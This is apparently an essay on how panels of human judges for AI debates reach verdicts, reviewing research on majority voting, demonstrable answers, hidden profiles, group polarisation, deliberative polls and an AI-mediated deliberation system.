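Condorcet's formula for majority votes assumes that each judge's accuracy stays the same as the panel grows. If larger panels make people read less carefully, the formula overestimates how often the majority is right. Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time, and her accuracy falls as more judges join her. The falling accuracies in the third column are invented for illustration, and all the calculations assume that judges' errors are independent.

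| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge stays at 70% | Accuracy of each judge if effort falls | Majority right if effort falls | Individual accuracy needed to match one careful judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 66% | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63% | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 58% | 70.8% | 57.7% |

Eleven judges are 22 percentage points more accurate than one if individual accuracy stays fixed, but less than a point more accurate if it falls, and they cost 11 times as much. With falling accuracy, three judges still gain about three points over one, less than half of what the formula predicts. The last column shows how small a drop in individual accuracy would cancel the benefit. If being on a panel of three lowers each judge's accuracy from 70% to 63.7%, the developer could get the same accuracy by paying one judge who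 knows that she alone decides the verdict.

The real loss could be greater, because judges who skim are also likely to share more of their mistakes. They may all favour the debater who writes more fluently, when careful reading might have led them to notice different flaws in an argument.

A developer could measure the effect of shared responsibility with practice debates whose answers are known. The developer would tell a random half of the judges that they alone decide each debate, and tell the rest that they are each one of 11 judges. Both groups would read the same transcripts, and the judges would have no contact with each other. The difference in individual accuracy would show how much accuracy judges lose when they share responsibility. A third group could also be told that they are each one of 11, but warned in advance that a neutral reviewer will ask for their reasons. Their accuracy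 would show how much of that loss accountability can recover.

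## Discussion: when exchanging reasons leads a group to the right answer

When a group votes, the vote of a judge who has spotted the decisive flaw in an argument counts no more than that of a colleague who missed it. If they talk, she can point out the flaw, and he may change sides. How often this happens depends largely on whether she can show him that she is right.

### How many members have to be right

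In *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), the psychologist James Davis proposed a general way to describe what groups do with their members' opinions. A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group verdict for each initial split of opinion. Suppose a question has one right answer. Let *π*ₖ be the probability that exactly *k* members are right before they talk, and *d*ₖ the probability that a group with *k* right members gives the right answer. The probability that the group is right is then

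Σ *π*ₖ × *d*ₖ, summed over every possible *k*.

The table works this out for four people who each have a 30% chance of being right, independently of one another.

| Members right at the start | How often this happens | Group verdict if one right member is enough | If two are needed | If three are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.0% | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 41.2% | right | wrong | wrong |
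| 2 | 26.5% | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 7.6% | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.8% | right | right | right |
| **Group right overall** | | **76%** | **35%** | **8%** |

The same four people can therefore do very well or very badly as a group. If the majority decides and a coin toss settles two-two splits, the group is right 22% of the time, less often than one person alone.

Psychologists call the rule in the third column "truth wins", and the rule under which a correct member needs one ally "truth-supported wins". To find out which rule a group follows, researchers usually ask people to answer alone, record what the groups then decide, and look for the rule that fits best. A good fit doesn't show how the group reached its decision, because a correct member might have persuaded the others by explaining her answer well or by sounding sure of it.

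### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis explained why some tasks need fewer correct members than others. The explanation is demonstrability, which is how far a correct answer can be shown to be correct to people who do not yet hold it. They gave four conditions:

1. The members accept a common system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve it.
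3. Members who cannot solve it themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain the solution.

A well-known puzzle meets all four. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who hears this argument can check it in seconds, no matter who makes it.

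Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra can't derive this from anything the rest of her group accepts, so she can only insist. It helps a great deal if a second person remembers it too. In Laughlin's experiments, groups typically needed two correct members to reach the right answer on vocabulary questions and verbal analogies, while one was usually enough on mathematical problems. When a question is a matter of taste or judgement, the initial majority usually prevails, as it does in most juries.

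### The four cards

Discussion has produced its most striking gains on a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

The right answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break it, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number on its other side.

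David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 undergraduates in 1998.并9% of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six who discussed it.

That is a larger gain than "truth wins" can easily explain. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of five contains at least one solver 38% of the time, and a group of six 43% of the time. The 9% may be too low, since it comes from only 32 people. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) puts the usual success rate for individuals at 10% to 20%. At 20%, between 67% and 74% of the groups would contain a solver, which is close to what Moshman and Geil found. Alternatively, some groups may have put together an answer that no member had at the start. For example, one person might see that the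 4 is irrelevant, and another might ask what would happen if there were a vowel behind the 7.

People don't expect discussion to help this much. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report six studies in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, in which people solved the card puzzle and then estimated how well individuals and groups would do. Most of them, including specialists, underestimated the groups. An organiser who relies on intuition may therefore rule out discussion on the questions where it works best.

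### Arguments or confidence

Trouche and colleagues then tested whether the correct minority wins by argument or by sounding sure. They used a different puzzle:

*Paul, who has a wife, is looking at Linda. She is looking at Patrick, a bachelor. Is anyone married looking at anyone unmarried?*

The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she isn't married, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

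In one experiment, people answered this online and then read a single written argument against their answer. The argument came from another participant and included no name, voice or expression of certainty. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 people who had been right changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

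Among people who were wrong, the more confident half were no less likely to switch answers than the less confident half (42% compared with 36%, a difference well within chance). This suggests that confidence was not what made people hold on to their answers.

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether the winning argument merely sounded clever. They changed the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, and showed people the same argument, which was now invalid. Only one of 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it.

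These participants were reading, though, and a very confident speaker might be more persuasive face to face. So in another experiment, Swiss students solved the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who were right rose from 22% before discussion to 63% afterwards. All 11 groups in which at least one member had started with the right answer adopted it. In five of these, one person persuaded colleagues who all agreed on the same wrong answer, whereas Asch's participants had found it hard to stand alone against a unanimous group. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer although no member had started with it.

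Discussion helped most where a majority vote would have lowered accuracy. Here, if each person is right 22% of the time, three independent voters produce a correct majority only 12% of the time.

Eleven groups is a small number, and the perfect score depends on Trouche and colleagues' decision to leave out one group that had a correct member but chose the wrong answer. That group had argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, because it is unclear where a widower belongs. The exclusion seems fair because the group understood the logic, but the case also shows that a demonstration can fail when people question its terms.

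Confidence mattered more in a puzzle the researchers gave to ten-year-olds. A collector buys a stamp for €60 and sells it for €70, then buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for feels like a loss. Of the thirteen groups that had a member with the right answer, only eight adopted it. When the children with the wrong answer were more confident on average than those with the right one, one group in four got it right.

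The children who were right could add up the transactions correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't say what was wrong with the other answer. A judge on a panel might likewise give good grounds for her verdict and still lose the argument because she can't explain why the opposing debater's most attractive point fails.

Other researchers have found a larger role for confidence even on mathematical problems. In a 1997 study of pairs by Zarnoth and Sniezek, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right on easy problems adopted the right answer. But in 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. In 2013 Aramovich and Larson found one reason for this pattern. People who were the only ones in their group with the right answer, but were unsure of it, tended not to mention it. Whoever runs a panel should therefore ask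 every judge for her reasons, especially the hesitant judges.

### Are people better at judging reasons than at producing them?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning offers a general explanation for these results. In their view, reasoning evolved mainly for conversation, where people have to justify themselves and decide whether to accept what others tell them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account of the theory, a person who reasons alone mostly finds arguments for what she already believes, or picks the option that is easiest to defend.

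The theory predicts that people produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way but evaluate other people's reasons much more objectively and demandingly (Mercier and Sperber, ProSocial World, 2018). A speaker doesn't need to start with a strong argument if her listeners will object to a poor one and make her think of a better one. Mercier concludes that the more opinions conflict in a discussion, the more evaluating reasons outweighs producing them, and the better the outcome.

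In an extract from *How Minds Change*, McRaney (2022) describes an experiment in which Trouche, Mercier and their colleagues asked people to solve problems and write down their arguments. The researchers later showed each person an argument that person had written, but presented it as somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they did so more often when it was invalid.

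Some philosophers who criticize the theory agree that people reason better together, but think that reasoning evolved to improve what people know and decide, and that it does this best in conversation. This dispute matters little for designing a panel, because both sides expect discussion to help.

More importantly, people often evaluate other people's reasons badly. The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, for example, favoured the death-penalty research that agreed with them. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their results. They suggest that the argument about Linda was simple enough to produce a sudden insight, so people accepted it before they thought of objections. If that is correct, people are good at evaluating short proofs whose conclusions they have no reason to resist, but we can't assume that they are equally good when an argument is long or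 the conclusion is unwelcome.

The puzzles also have answers that experts agree on. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that on some probability problems experts had argued about for years, arguments for the standard answer convinced people no more than arguments against it. In 1993 Levin and Druyan had schoolchildren discuss a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and discussion made their answers worse. Probably none of the children knew the concept needed for the right answer, so the wrong answer may well have had the better arguments.

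People can also learn from others without cooperating. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the card puzzle with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from payoffs. Judges of an AI debate could pool information, but on a question nobody can check, they would get no feedback about who was right.

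If the asymmetry is real, a lone judge who reads an AI debate should already have much of the benefit that Mercier and Sperber describe, because she is evaluating others' reasons. Once she joins a panel discussion, she also has to produce reasons for her own verdict. Her colleagues may catch her mistakes, but she may also start to defend those mistakes.

### Averaging the conclusions of several small groups

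Most of these experiments compare a group with its own members. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) used a much harder comparison. First, 5,180 people in an auditorium estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

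The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. When they averaged the conclusions of four groups, the result had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Averaging group conclusions was better than averaging the estimates of the same number of separate people only with three or more groups. One group did no better than five separate people, and two groups did no better than ten.

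Averaging 1,400 estimates removes nearly all the random error but not a bias that most of the crowd shares. The groups' conclusions were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates. Discussion also made estimates more alike within each group and more different between groups, so averaging across groups still cancelled many errors. For the same reason, the average of five revised estimates, each from a member of a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates.

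A second chance to answer explains little of this. On the questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. Discussion is therefore the likely cause, although the control is imperfect because people did not get an extra minute to think about those questions on their own.

Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' conclusions with seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates, including taking the median and giving confident members more weight. The real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done. People's memories of a one-minute conversation are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the groups' advantage over the simple rules.

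Verdicts in an AI debate can't move part of the way towards the truth as estimates can, but the design would still be easy to copy. A developer with nine judges could form three panels of three, let each panel discuss the debate, and take the majority of the three panel verdicts. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and errors are independent. Nine separate votes would give a correct majority 73.3% of the time. If the panels only counted votes internally, each would be right 64.8% of the time and the majority of panels 71.6%, so splitting the judges up slightly lowers accuracy. Discussion would make up for this if it raised each panel's accuracy from 64.8% to just over 66%. Members of different panels would need to avoid talking to each other, because a mistake could otherwise spread between panels.

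### When discussion beats counting votes

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, compared votes before and after discussion in much larger groups. At a science festival held in 11 French towns, 1,958 visitors sat in groups averaging nearly 60 people. Each group received one problem, and people thought about it alone for five minutes, then talked to their immediate neighbours for ten, and wrote down an answer every minute.

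Thirteen groups worked on a puzzle with a demonstrable answer, either the one about Paul and Linda or a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a baguette and a sweet. A majority was right in only two of these groups at the end of the silent phase, but in all 13 after discussion. On the Paul and Linda puzzle, the share of people with the right answer rose from 12% to 84%.

The researchers did not keep any group silent throughout, so extra thinking time may have contributed. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers makes this less plausible. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier let people in some groups discuss a puzzle with their neighbours, while people in other groups could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread through the groups that talked but little or not at all through the others, because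 seeing the correct answer does not much help someone who thinks it is wrong.

Mercier and Claidière also asked people to estimate how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73) and how many goals players scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145). Discussion helped less consistently on these factual questions. It made individual estimates more accurate on both, and it improved the average estimate in all six groups that estimated the lifts. On the World Cup goals, however, the average improved in two groups and got worse in two.

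The results differed because people's first guesses were wrong in different ways. Nearly everyone had guessed too few lifts, and discussion raised the guesses of whole groups. On the goals, some guesses were far too high and others too low. Discussion brought the most extreme guesses closer to the rest, which made the people who had made them more accurate but barely improved the average, because those errors had already cancelled out.

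When most judges are right and their mistakes are unrelated, counting votes is usually enough, and discussion adds little. Discussion helps most when most judges have made the same mistake and someone on the panel can demonstrate that it is one. Someone who looks only at the votes can't tell these two situations apart.

### What discussion leaves out

A correct member must mention what she knows before she can convince the others. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how often members fail to do this. Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates in a simulated political caucus. One candidate was the best on the full evidence. In some groups every member read all of the evidence, while in others each member read only a part, chosen to make the best candidate look worse than he was.

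An example in a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows how such a "hidden profile" works. Three people are choosing between candidates A and B. They all know the same three facts in favour of B. Each also knows two facts in favour of A, one that all three know and one that nobody else knows. Each person therefore prefers B. But together they know four facts in favour of A and only three in favour of B, so they would choose A if they pooled everything.

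When all members had all the facts, 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were split among members, fewer than a quarter did. Stasser and Titus argue that this happens because members tend to bring up facts that everyone already knows and facts that support their existing preferences.

Probability alone partly explains why groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Even if nobody is biased, the group can hear the common facts several times and never hear a decisive fact that only one member knows.

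In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the facts that all members knew than of the privately held facts, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Groups that mentioned more of the privately held facts made better decisions.

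Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same connection when groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

A group's discussion procedure can change what its members mention. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups whose members argued for assigned options discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. In an AI debate, the debaters already argue for assigned sides, so a panel of judges starts with the best case that each side could make and has to notice what is in it.

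### One transcript, different readings

Judges who read the same transcript have the same facts, so in this respect they resemble the groups that chose the right candidate 83% of the time. In a murder-mystery experiment, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (*Group composition and decision making*) found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when every member had the same evidence, which is encouraging for panels of people who have never met. Groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member held unique clues. The strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

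But judges in Michael and colleagues' debates often went wrong because they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, even though it was in front of them. If only one member of a panel notices such an argument, she has, in effect, private information. The points that everybody remembers, such as a vivid example or a confident closing line, are then likely to dominate the discussion.

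Suppose each of four judges has a 30% chance of noticing the decisive sentence. At least one notices it in 76% of debates. If a judge who notices it brings it up only half the time, perhaps because she assumes the others saw it too, the sentence enters the discussion in 48% of debates.

The comparison with hidden profiles is probably too pessimistic. Experimenters arrange the facts in a hidden profile so that nearly everyone starts on the wrong side, but what judges notice in a transcript won't necessarily favor the wrong answer. Judges can also show each other the line they are relying on, whereas someone who hears a new fact about a candidate has to take a colleague's word for it.

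In another respect the judges are worse off. People who know they were each given different information have a reason to ask what the others know, but judges who have all read the same pages may see no need to. An organiser could keep the transcript open during the discussion and have each judge mark, before anyone speaks, the sentences that most affected her verdict. This would take only a few minutes, though nobody seems to have tested it on AI debates.

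### Where an AI debate would fall

A dispute about what a document contains can closely resemble the bat and ball puzzle. For example, a debater might quote a story to show that a character was aboard a ship. Software confirms that the quotation is genuine, but one judge notices that the passage describes the previous year and can show the others the sentence with the date. One observant judge may be enough to lead the group to the right answer in such a case, because the judges all accept the text as the authority, can all read it, and don't need any special knowledge to see her point.

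Carro and colleagues gave neither debater privileged access to the answer, and chose topics outside their judges' expertise. Much in such a debate depends on claims such as whether a regulation really ended a market, or whether an aircraft was commercially viable. A judge can point out that a debater has contradicted itself or has not answered an objection. But if the whole dispute depends on a technical claim that nobody on the panel can verify, a judge who happens to be right about it, like the person who remembers Canberra, needs allies or a reputation for knowing the subject to persuade the others.

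Irving and colleagues designed debate to lead from large claims that a judge can't check to small ones that she can. In their example, an argument about a holiday ends with how long it takes to get a passport. If the debaters reach such a point within their word limit, the panel can hope for something like "truth wins", where one judge who is right can convince the others. If they stop earlier, the initial majority will probably prevail. Four judges who are each right 30% of the time on a misleading question would reach the correct verdict in 76% of debates in the first case and 22% in the second.

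## Group polarisation: why discussion can push a group further the way it already leaned

When nobody on a panel can demonstrate the right answer, the side that starts with more support usually wins. After talking to each other, the people on that side also tend to hold their shared view more strongly. Psychologists call it group polarisation when discussion makes the members' average view more extreme in the direction it already leaned. In politics, "polarisation" usually describes two camps moving apart, but in this sense a single group can polarise on its own.

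### From risk to attitudes

Research on group polarisation began with a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), which found that people accepted considerably more risk after discussing dilemmas in a group than they had alone. Each dilemma was about an imaginary person. In one, an engineer with a secure job can join a new company that will pay much better if it survives. Participants gave the lowest chance of survival at which they would advise him to move, so answering 3 in 10 meant accepting more risk than answering 7 in 10.

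Myers and Twenge report in *Social Psychology* that researchers replicated this "risky shift" in a dozen countries. But groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, generally ones where people had leaned towards caution from the start. Discussion seemed to strengthen whichever tendency was already there.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion also polarised opinions that had nothing to do with risk. French students rated statements about President de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and about Americans, whom they mostly didn't. They then discussed each statement in small groups and agreed on a joint rating. A year later David Myers and George Bishop put people with similar racial attitudes into groups to discuss race relations. The averages come from *Group-Induced Extremization* (1973), a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude.

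| Group and topic | Scale | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French students on de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| French students on Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| Less prejudiced groups on race | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
| More prejudiced groups on race | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 |

Most of these shifts are modest. The French students moved by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and on average they were still closer to neutral than to either end. But the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew from about 4 points to 6.4.

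The French students had to agree on a rating, so some may have given way to finish the task. But when Moscovici and Zavalloni asked for individual ratings afterwards, the shift was still there. In the studies that included people who answered twice without discussion, those people showed no such shift.

### When the average moves but most people don't

Conformity and polarisation are different changes, though they can happen together. Conformity narrows the spread of views. If three people at +1, +2 and +3 all move to +2, they have conformed completely without changing their average. Muzafer Sherif found this kind of convergence in the 1930s, when people judged aloud how far a point of light was moving. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, notes that polarisation seems to be the exact opposite of this convergence, and that Sherif's participants did not discuss their answers.

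Conformity can also produce polarisation. Lamm and colleagues give this example of a group of four on a scale from −5 to +5:

| Member | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | +5 |
| B | +2 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +1 |
| D | −2 | 0 |
| **Group average** | **+1.5** | **+2.0** |
| **Average distance from neutral** | **2.5** | **2.0** |

A group's average view can become more extreme when a lone dissenter gives up her objection, even if nobody ends up with a more extreme view than the majority held at the start. Lamm and colleagues argue that much of the polarisation in the early experiments arose this way, because most groups began with a majority on one side and a minority on the other.

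This can't be the whole explanation. In a 1971 experiment, Myers and Bishop used only issues on which participants already leaned clearly one way, and found that individuals' own positions moved further from neutral after discussion. Kogan and Wallach had not selected issues this way in an earlier experiment, and they found no such shift.

The two kinds of change affect a panel of judges differently. If the dissenter changes sides, a three-to-one vote becomes unanimous. If the other three only become surer of their view, their stated confidence rises but the vote stays at three to one.

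### Hearing more arguments for one side

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained polarisation by the arguments people hear in discussion. In their theory, each person knows only some of the arguments on an issue. People who lean towards a proposal mostly know arguments for it, so those are mostly what they hear from one another.

Suppose the stock contains eight arguments for a proposal and four against. Each of four people knows two arguments for and one against, and no two people know the same argument. Each therefore leans in favour by one argument. If they all say everything they know, each will know all twelve arguments and lean in favour by four. If all four had started with the same three arguments, they would have had nothing new to tell each other, and the theory predicts that they would not have moved.

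*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) summarises the evidence for this explanation. In two experiments from the 1970s, Burnstein and Vinokur gave people new arguments without revealing where the other group members stood, and their views still shifted. Other researchers found that the number of arguments and the side they favoured predicted the size of the shift well.

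Real discussions are also as lopsided as the theory requires. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment, 14 groups discussed six issues each, and on average 76% of the arguments favoured the side that most participants had preferred beforehand. Opinions shifted more when the discussion was more lopsided. That correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because groups that began further to one side also had more lopsided discussions.

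### Learning where the others stand

The rival explanation is social comparison. Many people want to be a little better than average by their group's standards, whether that means being bolder, fairer or more patriotic. Someone who thinks her colleagues average +1 might therefore put herself at +1.5. If she then learns that they average +1.5, she has to move to +2 to stay as far ahead. When everyone does this, the average rises even though nobody has offered a reason. Unlike Asch's participants, who conformed to avoid standing out, these people want to stand out slightly in a direction the group admires.

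People can polarise without any discussion. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Roper (1976) and Myers (1978) in which seeing other people's answers was enough.

Burnstein and Vinokur answered that when people learn that others hold a stronger view, they may try to think of reasons for it and persuade themselves. In 1975 they reported that people who learned others' choices shifted their own if they could then think about the same issue, but not if they had to think about a different one. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), they maintained that arguments alone were enough to explain the shift. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that comparison with others gave people the motive to shift, and that arguments made shifting easier.

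The two theories usually predict the same result, since most groups in these experiments leaned one way. Vinokur and Burnstein distinguished between them in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978) by forming groups with two camps of similar size. The camps should move apart if people compare themselves with those on their own side, but closer together if people respond to new arguments, because each camp hears many unfamiliar arguments from the other.

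In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together. The overall average also became more extreme, as in ordinary polarisation, but this effect was small by comparison. The camps moved less on commonly discussed topics, which fits the argument theory, because people would already have heard most of the arguments.

In 1986, Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles on the two explanations and concluded that both processes contribute, but that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures do not measure how much each process contributes to an ordinary conversation, because the experimenters chose how many arguments to supply and how clearly to show other people's positions. Increasing either would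 have produced a larger effect.

The relative influence of arguments and other people's positions may also depend on how ambiguous the question is. Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, found that with more ambiguous questions, others' positions had more effect and the effect he attributed to arguments shrank. Judges might therefore rely more on one another's leanings in a confusing debate than in a clear one.

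### Belonging to a side

A third explanation comes from self-categorisation theory, which holds that people who think of themselves as members of a group move towards the position that seems most typical of it. The most typical position is the one that best combines being close to the group's members with being far from outsiders, so it is not always the group's average.

Suppose four members of a group are at 0, +1, +2 and +3, and a rival group's members are at −1, −2 and −3. Each of the four has a ratio, which is her average distance from the rivals divided by her average distance from the other three members of her own group.

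| Position | Average distance from rivals | Average distance from own group | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| +1 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| +2 | 4 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| +3 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The group's average is +1.5, but +2 has the highest ratio, so the average rises if everyone moves towards +2. If the rivals were on the other side, at +4 and beyond, the most typical position would be below the average, and the theory predicts that the same four people would move the other way.

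Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested this prediction in 1990 with dilemmas about risk. Groups that compared themselves with a riskier group became more cautious, and groups that compared themselves with a more cautious one became riskier. Groups that compared themselves with both converged on their original average. Neither of the other explanations obviously predicts that the direction of the shift should depend on people outside the group.

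An earlier experiment by Willem Doise gives weaker support. Students discussed their own school, and some of them first guessed what students at a rival school thought of it. The groups that had guessed polarised somewhat more than the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant and disappeared when students gave individual ratings afterwards.

Judges of an AI debate may have no group to be loyal to, but they could easily come to see another group as rivals if an organiser told them how another panel had voted, or if a debate about vaccines reminded them of their political camp.

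### Hearing yourself say it

Stating an opinion several times can make it more extreme, even when nobody responds. Brauer and colleagues studied how much this contributes to group polarisation. They formed 35 groups of four people who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as federal health insurance and military spending. Members met repeatedly in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue written on a slip of paper while the other listened without replying. Under a fixed schedule, a person might state her view on one issue six times and never on another, and might hear about an issue up to five times.

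Afterwards everyone rated the issues on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers were 14 points from the middle. Adjusted for the first ratings, people's answers averaged 5.8 points from the middle on issues they had discussed and 4.8 on issues they had not.

Each time a person stated her view on an issue, she moved about 0.09 points further from the middle, so six statements would add about half a point. Hearing others more often had no reliable effect, but each additional person she heard added about 0.21 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

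The effect of speaking varied widely between groups. Brauer and colleagues transcribed conversations from 16 groups where the effect was strongest or weakest, and found that speaking had polarised people most where members repeated one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). In a second experiment, they told members of some groups to use each other's arguments and members of others not to. Repeated speaking again had a larger effect in the groups that reused arguments.

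This matters for a panel because it requires no new information. A judge says the debater for the ban gave a precise date. A colleague agrees that the date was impressive, and the first judge mentions it again when she sums up. All of them had already read the date in the transcript, but it may now seem a better reason than before.

*Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* (Keating, Van Boven and Judd, 2016) proposes that people underestimate how much even a short discussion with like-minded others polarises them, because they tend to see their own attitudes as unbiased. If so, asking judges afterwards whether the discussion influenced them is a poor substitute for recording their confidence before it starts.

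### Political discussions that polarised, and some that didn't

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, argued that these laboratory findings apply to juries, political parties and any other body that deliberates. He later tested the idea with David Schkade and Reid Hastie in Colorado, in an experiment published in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*

Researchers recruited about 60 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened out people whose views did not fit their city's reputation and formed ten groups of about six. Each group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether it should have affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

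The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, so members conformed and polarised at the same time. Because they gave their final opinions anonymously, fear of disapproval is unlikely to explain the whole change.

Deliberative polls produce a different result. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. The organisers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators. Participants can also question experts from competing sides. They then fill in a private questionnaire, and the groups do not have to agree.

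In 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at one such event, called America in One Room, discussing immigration, health care and three other subjects. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together, especially on proposals where they had been furthest apart. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending.

In a 2022 study, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for polarisation within the small groups at 21 deliberative polls. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no routine or strong tendency for groups to move towards the nearer extreme. If anything, groups became slightly more moderate.

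Sunstein had already suggested why deliberative polls might not polarise people. The groups contain people with different views, the materials present arguments for both sides, a moderator runs the discussion, and nobody has to reach a joint decision. Because the polls combine all four features, their results cannot show which one matters most. Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments suggest that mixed membership matters a lot, since putting two equal camps in one group was enough to bring them closer together.

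Like-minded people do not always become more extreme. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola grouped Democrats with Democrats and Republicans with Republicans, and asked them factual questions that the two parties tend to answer differently. People gave a numerical estimate, saw the estimates of others in their own party, and could then revise their own. The estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together.

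Two differences from the Colorado study probably matter. The questions had right answers, so people who were nearly right had some reason to keep their estimates, whereas nobody has that reason on a question about affirmative action. The participants also saw only numbers, so they could not give each other one-sided arguments or repeat their own. It is still risky for like-minded judges to exchange opinions before they vote, because doing so can enlarge a wrong majority even while the average estimate improves.

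### Discussion through an AI mediator

An organiser could also put an AI system between members to prevent them from influencing one another directly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. In an experiment published in 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested it with groups of up to five people in the UK, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

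1. Each person wrote a short opinion, without meeting the others.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements of what the group had in common.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the winning drafts.
5. People ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received revised statements to choose from.

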